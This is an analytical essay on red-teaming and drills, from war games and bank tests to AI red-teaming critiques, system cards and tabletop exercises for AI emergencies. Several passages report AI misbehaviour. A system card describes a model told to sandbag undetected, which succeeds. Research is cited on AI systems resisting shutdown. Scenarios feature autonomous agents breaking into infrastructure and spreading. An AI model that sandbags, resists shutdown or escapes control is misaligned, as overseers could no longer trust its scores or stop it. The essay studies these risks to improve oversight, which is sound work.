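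The organizers could have recorded the sinking as a result, restored the ships, and announced that the rest would be a scripted rehearsal of landings and command procedures. Instead, they restricted what red could do and kept calling the exercise free play. The command conceded in its final report that red's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed a blue victory. That victory was therefore no evidence that the new methods would beat an enemy who could choose what to do. The first days were much more informative, although they were a single trial, because they showed that a fleet relying on intercepted radio traffic could be surprised by an enemy who stopped using the radio.

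### How threat-led bank tests work

Financial regulators have developed covert tests that address several of these problems. The Bank of England introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

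The bank starts by identifying its most critical services, such as payments, and the systems behind them. An outside intelligence firm then investigates who is likely to attack the bank and how. It studies what criminal groups and hostile states have recently done to similar firms, and what an attacker could find out about this one, perhaps the names of its system administrators or a password leaked from another website. The red team builds its scenarios from these findings, which makes it hard for managers to choose a mild threat, although they still have a say in which systems to include. The scenarios also lean towards known attacks as a result.

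The red team attacks the bank's live systems, and the EU rules require this to last at least 12 weeks. The regulator and a small control team inside the bank know about the test, but the security staff who are supposed to detect the attack do not. The control team can step in if the staff spot something suspicious and are about to call the police or disconnect a payment system. It can also suspend a test that threatens real customers. The red team may not deliberately interrupt critical services or destroy equipment.

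If the red team has spent weeks failing to trick anyone into revealing a password, the control team can give it a "leg-up" in the form of an ordinary employee's login, so that it can test the defences further in. Like the refloating of the fleet, this overrides a result to learn more. But the bank records the leg-up, so nobody should mistake the later stages for an unaided break-in.

After the test, the defenders learn about it, and the two teams compare what the testers did with what the security staff saw. The bank then has to plan repairs. Since the detailed results are confidential, customers have to trust the regulator's judgment of how serious the weaknesses were. It is also hard to show that the tests prevent real attacks, because the banks that have to take them are large and would spend heavily on security anyway.

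### What surprise costs, and when to announce

Unannounced drills can do serious harm when people believe they are in danger. In December 2022, a children's psychiatric hospital in Michigan held an unannounced drill in which staff and patients heard over the loudspeaker that armed intruders were in the building. People hid and called the emergency services, and police who had not been told about the drill arrived with their weapons ready. The state later agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit over the drill. The hospital may have learned something about how its staff would react to a gunman, but it could have taught them where to hide without frightening anyone.

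Deception can also damage employees' trust in their organisation. In December 2020, GoDaddy, an internet company, sent its staff a phishing test disguised as an email about a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded and learned that they would get extra security training instead of the money. The company apologised. The test was realistic, since a criminal might well have used the same trick, but a security team depends on employees to report their mistakes quickly, and people who feel humiliated by the team may be slower to do so.

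Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to assume that the next strange event is another test. Some organisations therefore require everyone to treat a suspected test as real until the control group says otherwise. In a hospital, this rule could mean diverting an ambulance for an exercise.

A test can also lead an organization to focus on whatever it measures. After the 2015 results leaked, the TSA retrained its screeners and stopped sending some passengers through quicker lanes. By spring 2016, queues were so long that thousands of people were missing flights, though rising passenger numbers and a shortage of screeners also contributed. A covert test measures how many weapons get through, but not how many people miss flights or the danger of crowding people into the hall in front of the checkpoint. Bombers attacked that part of Brussels airport in March 2016.

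Announced practice is better when people are still learning, when the task itself is dangerous, or when participants cannot meaningfully agree to be frightened. The US National Academies (2025), in *School Active Shooter Drills*, recommended that schools announce such drills beforehand and avoid realistic simulations of an attack. Announcing a test of physical capacity also does little to undermine it. For example, if a crew must connect a fire engine to a reactor within an hour, knowing the date will not make the connection physically easier, although it may mean that the best crew takes part.

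It would make sense for the hospital to let the nurses practise with paper charts first, then stop telling them the date of the exercise, and later the scenario as well. A surprise outage on a ward where the nurses have never seen the charts would put patients at risk and only confirm what the managers already knew.

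## Purpose, threat model and scope in generative-AI red-teaming

A bank's red team starts by finding out who might attack the bank, but people who test a language model often start with an instruction to make it produce something harmful. Those testers have to decide for themselves what counts as harmful and who would ask for it.

### One exercise, from model version to report

Suppose the hospital is about to put its chatbot on its website. Before testing starts, someone has to decide exactly what to test. The chatbot consists of a language model rented from a developer, the hospital's own written instructions, a filter that blocks some answers and a connection to the appointment system. Testers who examined only the developer's model would learn nothing about the filter or the appointment connection. If the developer replaces the model a week after the test, the hospital will be running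 a chatbot that nobody has tested.

The hospital then has to tell its testers what to look for. The quick way is to give ten people an afternoon to "find harmful outputs". They get the chatbot to swear, insult a surgeon and write a rude limerick, but nobody asks it for another patient's records, because rudeness is quicker to produce. They hand in sixty transcripts, and the hospital makes the chatbot more polite.

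With a stated threat model, the same ten people would spend the afternoon differently. The hospital might worry that a patient's former partner will try to find out when she will next be in the building. The former partner knows her name and date of birth and has an ordinary account, a few free evenings and no technical training. Each tester plays the former partner with exactly those means, and succeeds by learning anything about the appointment. If all ten fail, the hospital has some evidence that the chatbot can withstand this kind of attacker, but none about how it would fare against a criminal gang with programmers.

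A threat model built around an attacker also leaves out people who mean no harm. A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, and a wrong answer could do more damage than a leaked appointment. To test for that risk, the hospital would need a second exercise, with testers who write like tired parents and a children's pharmacist to judge the answers.

The testers should keep every conversation, including the failures, so that a reader can see how many attempts each success took. Reviewers then judge the transcripts against a standard they wrote beforehand. The report gives the model version, the threat model, the testers, the time they had and what they found. After the repairs, the testers repeat the old conversations and try some new ones, since a repair that blocks one wording of a request may not block another.

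The official US definition of AI red-teaming, from the 2023 executive order, would have covered both the afternoon of limericks and the hunt for the appointment. It described testing usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. Feffer and colleagues point out that it did not specify which harms to look for, who besides the developer should take part, what resources they should have or how they should report. The order directed the Commerce Department and other agencies to draw up guidelines. The government later rescinded the order, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) still gives a working definition in nearly the same words.

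### The 2024 critique

Feffer and colleagues searched reports and news stories to find out what companies and researchers were doing under the name of red-teaming, and settled on six exercises. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth exercise was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023.

Some of these exercises had a specific aim, such as investigating risks to national security, but broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might go wrong, so developers hoped that loose instructions would lead testers in many directions. With limited time, some testers instead kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, while two of the company exercises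 lasted six or seven months before release.

In three of the six cases, the public could see examples of the harmful behaviour. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks. In other cases, companies considered the details too sensitive to publish. No report included the full cost of an exercise.

Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The exercises may still have been useful, since a developer could have fixed the problems and then released the model safely. But developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a company's own testers will probably never recommend blocking a release, and that outside testers might recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

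They also reviewed 104 research papers and sorted them by the kind of risk studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with what they call dissentive risks, such as hate speech and bloody images, where people disagree about what counts as harmful or how much it matters. Nineteen dealt only with consentive risks, such as leaks of private information, which they consider unacceptable in any context. Fourteen covered both, and two started without a fixed definition of harm.

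The methods varied just as much. In 20 papers, people wrote the tests and checked the answers by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used an automated search that kept altering a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as the training data or poor support for less common languages. Some researchers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user typing questions, while others assumed someone who could tamper with the model's training.

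Feffer and colleagues think that researchers spend too much effort on dissentive risks, and that trying to remove them makes models refuse harmless questions, such as how to buy a can of Coke. Their two categories are less distinct than the counts make them look, and they acknowledge that the categories are two ends of a spectrum. For example, they treat phishing material as unacceptable in any context, but a company that tests its own staff, as GoDaddy did, has to write a phishing email.

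Feffer and colleagues partially checked their findings against public comments that the standards agency NIST had requested on AI red-teaming and related subjects. Companies, universities and civil society groups all asked for a clearer definition of red-teaming, and even companies that had been doing it for some time wanted guidance. Google complained that the term had become a "catch-all" for safety testing. OpenAI said it retests ChatGPT when its interface changes, even if the underlying model does not. Respondents disagreed most sharply about external testing. Google wanted rules to call for external testers only "where necessary and technologically feasible", while Mozilla and other civil society groups considered independent testing essential.

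The researchers also held a workshop with experts from industry, government and universities, who agreed on the need for a working definition, common standards and tests of whole systems. Their agreement is weaker confirmation, since the researchers organised the event and two of them sat on its panels. The panellists did not settle whether red-teaming has to be adversarial.

In a paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues say they think red-teaming is useful and that companies may do it well in private. But they think that offering it as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater".

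Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They used only public information, and companies may have done much more than they disclosed. Six cases found through a news search cannot show how common any practice was. Most of the exercises took place in 2022 and 2023 on models that mainly produced text, while current models can also browse the web and operate other software.

### Questions for the testers

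The paper ends with a bank of questions for anyone planning an exercise. Before starting, the team should establish which version of the model it will test, what safeguards that version has and whether the public can already use it. The team should state a threat model and whether it wants a few examples of weaknesses, a broad survey or an assessment of one specific risk. If it has a specific weakness in mind, it should explain why that one matters most and how much risk would be acceptable. It should also decide what counts as success and whether another team could repeat the work.

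The questions about the exercise itself cover who is on the team, why the organisers chose them and what they might overlook. They also cover whether the team's time and computing power match a real adversary's, and what instructions, access and tools the team gets. Afterwards, the team should record what the exercise cost, who may read the findings and why it is withholding any details. Someone has to take charge of the repairs, and the team should explain how it will check them and who will hold that person to account.

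The question about acceptable risk may be the most useful one for the hospital, because managers have to answer it before they know the result. If they agree that one leaked appointment will delay the launch, they will find it harder to decide later that one leak in ten is fairly good.

The question bank sets no pass mark, so the hospital could answer every question truthfully about its afternoon of limericks and still have run a poor test. Feffer and colleagues offer the questions as a starting point. The answers would at least let a patient or a journalist see how little the hospital had tested.

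### A model, a product and a workplace

Two of Anthropic's products show how much a red-teaming result can depend on which product was tested. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

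In June 2026, Anthropic reported on the cybersecurity skills of an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. On tasks such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detected such requests and passed them to that older model. A claim that "the model" was very good at such attacks would therefore be true of Mythos 5 but not of Fable 5. The Fable result shows what an ordinary customer can do while the safeguards hold, and the Mythos result is a better guide to what someone could do after getting past them.

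Testing the finished product still leaves out the setting in which people use it. The hospital's chatbot may refuse every request for another patient's records and yet reveal one because the appointment system sent it the wrong file. Or it may give correct advice about a dose that a hurried nurse copies into the wrong chart. The setting can also prevent harm, since even a chatbot that users can easily manipulate cannot leak appointments it has no access to.

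Majumdar and colleagues therefore want red-teaming at two levels. At the "micro" level, red teams test the model, as most AI teams do now. The "macro" level covers the seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would ask how users might rely on the system too much, and whether anyone will be able to see what the system is doing.

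This sense of the word is close to the Cabinet Office's, in which red-teaming means organised challenge to a group's proposals. It could save the hospital a lot of trouble, because someone might ask early on why the chatbot needs access to the appointment system. But it also stretches the term to include much of what any careful planning committee does. A meeting that questions assumptions is hard to fail, so a hospital that held such meetings could truthfully say it had red-teamed the chatbot at every stage, even if nobody had attacked it.

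*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of whole systems but proposes a narrower remedy, which is to make AI red-teaming a branch of the older practice in computer security. Real attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. The two kinds of testers hardly overlap at present. In a literature review the paper cites, none of the 69 papers on computer-security red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none described the preparatory stage of an engagement or an attack on the surrounding software.

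They also criticise AI testers for vague or unrealistic threat models. Researchers may celebrate getting a model to explain something dangerous without asking whether a web search would have turned up the same information. But Feffer and colleagues point out that questions about bomb-making are a standard test even though some of the information is on Wikipedia, because answering them against the developer's rules is good evidence that a model's safeguards are weak. Failing the test is still poor evidence that the model puts the public in more danger.

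Others hold that AI is too different from ordinary software for this merger. Security teams can often repair a software flaw with a small code change, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and their causes are hard to trace. These critics want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and worry that borrowed rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that computer security also has some unfixable flaws, and that it adapted to the internet and cloud computing without starting again.

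Their proposal suits the hospital's former partner better than the tired parent. Computer-security teams are good at imitating someone who wants to get in, and they mostly worry about harm to the organisation that hired them, whereas the parent isn't trying to get in and the harm falls on a child. Sinha and colleagues recommend adding outside specialists such as psychologists for risks of this kind. That seems sensible, but the exercise then has little to do with imitating an adversary. Three of this paper's researchers also worked on the 2024 critique, so the agreement between the two on threat models and whole systems is not independent.

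### Who the testers are

Almost anyone could play the former partner for an afternoon, but testing whether a model would help a trained biologist do something dangerous takes trained biologists. In the six cases, Feffer and colleagues found teams of invited experts, teams of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and language models that attacked other models. Developers often published crowdworkers' hourly pay but not what the experts cost. The experts seem to have had far more time, and some could use a version of the model without its safeguards, while crowdworkers and visitors had only ordinary API access.

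The DEF CON event took place less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and Majumdar and colleagues describe it as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Each visitor tried one task within a short time limit. An event like this can introduce many people to red-teaming and bring in testers whom companies would not have thought to hire. But because each person had so little time, harms that take days of work to uncover may have gone entirely untested. A developer could fairly say after such an event that the public had tested its model, but not that the testing was thorough.

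In a survey of people at leading AI laboratories and other experts, 98% agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should commission external red teams. But an external team may depend on the laboratory for access, payment and permission to publish. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an internal tester said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model let that knowledge guide where they look for faults, and become less inventive.

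Outsiders who test uninvited also face legal risk. The two Coalfire employees in Iowa were arrested even though they had been invited. Sinha and colleagues write that the usage policies of leading AI companies often give no protection to researchers who attack a model in good faith. They suggest that companies promise reasonable legal protection and let testers publish after a waiting period. In return, testers would stay within agreed limits and report their findings through the proper channels.

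### Pressure to let the defenders win

Ren and colleagues studied what happens to testers at work by interviewing 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The participants came from technology companies, specialist testing firms, universities and government projects. They were 26 years old on average, and more than half had been doing the work for under a year.

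Eleven of them said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win because it would save a lot of trouble.

Another belonged to a team that broke into an AI weather-forecasting system and found that it could pause the system's sensors. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them to promote the product on social media. They ordered the team to stop once it became clear that the flaw was in the basic design and the defenders could not fix it. After Millennium Challenge, there was at least a report acknowledging that the organisers had constrained the red side. A manager's hint leaves no such record,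 and someone who later read that the defences had held would have no reason to doubt it.

Other participants described a threat model that consisted of a list. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat them. Somebody will notice if a test like this fails, but it can reveal only the harms that the people who wrote the list had thought of. An engineer at a shopping company said it would not be the least compliant with regulation in its industry, but would "aim to be the second least". When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to customers of the company's own shop.

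The testers were often junior and outnumbered. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the whole red team was four part-time interns. Most employers offered no psychological help to testers who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic material. In one company, managers gradually moved the pornography work from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

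The study cannot show how common any of this is, even in China. Participants recruited one another and described their own workplaces, with nobody to contradict them. Some tested shopping and weather software, which has little to do with the largest language models. China's rules on banned content may explain some of the keyword lists. Some of the stories are more encouraging. The team behind a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to see test users who showed signs of distress. The interviews are still valuable because a boss's hint is unlikely to appear in public documents. They also fit Rae and Alexander's hypotheses about why people explain away the results of safety checks.

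### What can be said for loose aims and secrecy

A strict threat model can also cause testers to miss other failures. If the hospital tests only for what the former partner might do, it will not discover that the chatbot tells people with chest pains to book an appointment for next month. Someone trying out the chatbot with no particular goal might discover this. Users can ask a language model almost anything, and developers regularly fail to predict what their models will do, so there is a good case for letting some testers explore freely.

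Feffer and colleagues' own paper provides the best evidence for this. Developers had already checked all six sets of models by other means, including automatic toxicity scores and standard question sets, and in every case red-teaming found harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods seemed to have missed. These exercises met the first two conditions of the working criterion used here, since the models could fail and somebody noticed when they did.

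This answers the charge that red-teaming finds nothing, but it does not support a claim that a model is safe, because testers who search freely until they find something cannot report how much they have missed. Lack of time also contributed as much as loose instructions to the testers' tendency to return to easy targets. None of the six exercises gave a large and varied group both loose instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues suggest trying this, with experts on hand to assess what the group finds. The hospital could do something similar on a small scale by letting a few patients and nurses use the chatbot for a month, then writing threat models for the worst problems they found.

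Secrecy can be reasonable too, since a full account of how testers got dangerous biological advice from a model would help others get it. In its comments to the standards agency, Google argued for following the custom in computer security, where companies need not publish a flaw unless users have to act on it or someone has already exploited it to harm them. But this only justifies withholding the attacks. A developer can publish how many testers it used, how long they worked, what access they had and which areas they did not examine without helping anyone misuse the model.

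### System cards in late 2026

System cards from autumn 2026 clarify several points that the records of 2022 and 2023 left unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, specifies that the company ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI therefore warns that the tests measure only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the other layers, which include automatic classifiers and a search for abuse after it happens.

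According to the card, one set of attacks consisted of fixed prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models' low scores on this set were to be expected, and those scores make Astra's advantage look larger than it would on a neutral set. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training. In a second test, the attackers could adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a stated number of attempts, which avoids comparing one try with hundreds.

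Elsewhere, the card reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of attacks that hid hostile instructions in material it was reading, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's alignment tests examine whether the model stays within its instructions and its authority. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its account of their limits, adding that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also told Astra to underperform on purpose without being detected, and it succeeded. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI reports that it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but the result gives readers a reason not to take a low score on a dangerous skill at face value.

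The companies name outside testers in the cards. OpenAI worked with the security company Gray Swan. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the research organisation METR examined how much the model could speed up AI research, and that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the risk as low. In the same card, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

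The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports a biology exercise, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideus were. The participants and graders were guessing how the work would have gone without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that didn't have it.

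Testing has now led a developer to hold a model back, so the 2024 finding that it never does no longer holds. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that expert-led tests of Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity, and slowed development while it strengthened its protections, before releasing the model. In both cases, the results changed what the company did, which was the hardest condition to show that older exercises had met.

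Readers can still struggle to tell what result would have changed a decision. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows how high the numbers would have had to go, and doubts that this kind of exercise will catch the first model that does cross the threshold. A reader who sees a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 cannot tell how close the model came without knowing whether the limit is 4 or 8.

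## Tabletop exercises for AI emergencies

AI red-teaming looks for dangerous behaviour before a model harms anyone. The scenario in a tabletop exercise for an AI emergency starts later, when a model seems to be doing damage and the people in charge have to decide what to do. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a plan for AI systems that escape human control, observes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing such incidents but very little on responding to them.

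### Two hours in a meeting room

Suppose the company that rents the hospital its language model holds a tabletop exercise. Thousands of customers also use the model to run agents, programs that carry out tasks on other computers without step-by-step instructions. The players are the deputy chief executive, a lawyer, and the heads of security, engineering and communications.

The facilitator hands the participants an alert timed at ten past four on a Friday. AI agents working for one customer have logged in to a water company's control system, using passwords that nobody there remembers issuing. The head of security thinks it could be an authorised penetration test, but the customer isn't answering the phone. Twenty minutes later, an analyst reports similar logins from three other accounts and warns that some may be false alarms.

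The players could suspend the four accounts, stop all the agents, or switch off the model, which would also shut down the hospital's chatbot. The deputy thinks only the chief executive, who is on a plane, can order a general shutdown, while the head of security thinks it is a security decision. They argue for fifteen minutes before agreeing to stop all the agents. The lawyer then has to call the government without knowing whether the cause is a criminal, a software fault or a model acting on its own. When a reporter calls at half past five, the head of communications drafts a statement that the company has contained the problem, but the lawyer questions whether they know that.

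They "know" only because the head of engineering said "we'd stop the agents" and the facilitator accepted it. Each step of the exercise raises some questions that the players can settle by talking and others that they would have to try out:

| Step | What players can test by talking | What they have to try out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Whether they agree on who should receive it | Whether the monitoring software notices an imitation attack, and whether anyone responds at night |
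| Evidence | How sure they want to be before acting | Whether analysts can search the logs fast enough to tell an attack from a false alarm |
| Shutdown | Who can order it, and which customers it would hurt | Whether the agents stop, how long it takes and whether the service restarts properly |
| Call to government | Which agency to call, and what the lawyer will allow | Whether somebody there answers and can act on the information |
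| Public statement | Whether the wording goes beyond the evidence | Whether the company can publish it if its own network is down |

To test the shutdown, the company could start a few hundred harmless agents on its real servers, give the order and count how many are still running ten minutes later. It might discover that agents on a cloud provider's machines need a separate command, or that the shutdown also locks out the engineers who have to check it. A successful test would still leave some doubt, because harmless test agents don't resist, while Gruetzemacher cites research in which AI systems did resist shutdown. The command also wouldn't reach a stolen copy of the model on another computer.

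The organisers of the Mihama drill assumed that their warning siren worked, but a facilitator doesn't have to assume that everything works, even in a meeting room. The facilitator could tell the players that a tenth of the agents are still running and see whether anyone has a plan for that. The players would learn whether they are ready for a partial failure, but not how likely one is, because the figure is made up.

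The tabletop could, however, meet the full working criterion on the question of authority, which requires that failure be possible, that someone notice it and that it change something. If the company decides beforehand that players must take no more than five minutes to name the person authorized to order a shutdown, fifteen minutes of argument is a failure. The evaluator will record it, and the company could fix the problem within days by writing a one-page rule.

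### Rehearsing a revolt

Some of the emergencies that AI companies rehearse are political. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an October report for the news site Axios, Curi (2026) wrote that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water, and turn the public and politicians against the industry.

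The planners assumed Democrats would gain from the November elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also expected a shutdown to be difficult, because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on AI construction, and anyone can already download capable models. According to Curi, the planning includes red-teaming for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster.

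An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The article doesn't establish that the companies are preparing for the publicity around an accident while neglecting the accident itself. It covers political planning by executives, and the engineers who would have to stop a runaway agent may well rehearse separately. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might decline to discuss its drills with a reporter whether it had excellent ones or none.

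Failure means something different in the political planning than in a technical drill. If the aim is to influence Congress, the company fails when Congress passes a law it dislikes, and participants don't need to know whether the agents stopped. The planning may still be useful to the public. Japan's prime minister had to ask during an accident whether reactors could explode, and if Congress first learns how AI services work during a blackout, it may write a poor law. But the companies would be teaching legislators about the regulation of those same companies.

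One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch on advanced AI, but Curi reports that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. The companies could probably contribute more to that debate by trying to shut down their own systems and telling Congress what happened than by holding briefings.

### What the companies promised

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to hold "safety drills". An internal Safety Advisory Group would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted to use the drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies, settle on default responses to some foreseeable ones, and find out how those responses would hold up against the pressures of its own business and culture. The last aim was unusually frank, since the hardest part of switching off a profitable service may be deciding to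 do it. But the yearly minimum was only a recommendation, so OpenAI could miss it without breaking its promise. OpenAI also did not specify whether anyone in a drill would have to switch anything off.

The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leaves the drills out of its main text. Its list of what the company will make public about major releases includes the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for going ahead, but not exercises.

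In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its compliance with new laws. The *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines an incident response plan in which staff judge how serious a report is, notify the right teams, contain the problem and look for its cause. OpenAI may then hold a retrospective "if needed". The outline covers real incidents and does not commit OpenAI to rehearsing the plan.

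The statement to Axios shows that OpenAI still holds exercises of some kind, even though the promise is missing. But the spokesperson seemed to describe a tabletop exercise, and gave no dates, scenarios or results. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any team could have failed, or whether OpenAI has ever timed a shutdown.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 was more specific about scenarios. The company committed to writing procedures for pausing a model's training, and for responding to security incidents involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and severe jailbreaks of released models. It also committed to running exercises to make sure it was ready. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its current commitments may differ.

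### The US government's playbook

In June 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cyber incident that involved an AI system and discussing how they would share information about it. They came from the FBI, the National Security Agency and companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia. CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies took part.

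CISA's press release the next day quoted ten company executives on the value of the event but did not name any weakness the event had exposed, though press releases rarely do. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the objectives, which were to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine companies' procedures, identify areas for improvement and assess what everyone needed. These are sensible aims for a first meeting, but they set no standard for participants to meet, so the exercise would have been hard to fail.

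The second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, was closer to a test. By then CISA had drafted a playbook for AI incidents, and it tried out the draft on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators that use AI. The people who would have to use the playbook could have found it unworkable, and CISA could still rewrite it. When CISA published the playbook in January 2025, it said the two exercises, which had involved about 150 specialists, had helped refine it. CISA gave no example of a change, so readers have to take that claim on trust.

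The playbook explains how companies can report AI incidents and what CISA may do with the information. Because reporting is voluntary, a security chief who says during an exercise that the company would call CISA is predicting what its lawyers and chief executive would allow in a real emergency, which the exercise cannot test.

CISA also promised to update the playbook regularly. Contacts made at a tabletop exercise are useful only while the people who made them stay in their jobs, and in July 2025 the partnership that had run the exercises lost most of its support staff after the government failed to renew a contract in time. Cybersecurity Dive, citing anonymous sources, reported that the number of contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10.

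### Research exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, uses tabletop exercises to explore crises that have not happened yet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, with no known motive.

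The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack, and the two responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were acting alone, the players wanted China's help in locking down networks. In all four runs, players also questioned whether the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications everyone would need to coordinate a response.

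These doubts are informed opinions, and no one tried to shut anything down. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also had them assume that the agents had already spread around the world. A scenario is a poor test of preparedness if no government could handle it, or if any government could. But RAND was trying to find out what a government would need, and didn't offer the result as proof that anyone was ready.

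Smith and colleagues suggest letting players in future runs trace an attack quickly, to see how much it helps. This would be a good use of a tabletop exercise because it could show whether the ability is worth paying for, though not whether anyone can develop it.

RAND used the same format for a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. A second report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Biosecurity experts had wanted these for years, so some participants may have held that view before the exercises began.

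Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France produced stronger evidence about governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session in each country, organised with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed. In the second turn, a competitor's equally capable model became available for anyone to download, so the government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

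The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, because they had no independent way to check. The delay is better evidence about preparedness than an opinion would be, because it happened to senior officials during the exercise. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis. A government that did so could repeat the exercise and see whether its officials decided sooner.

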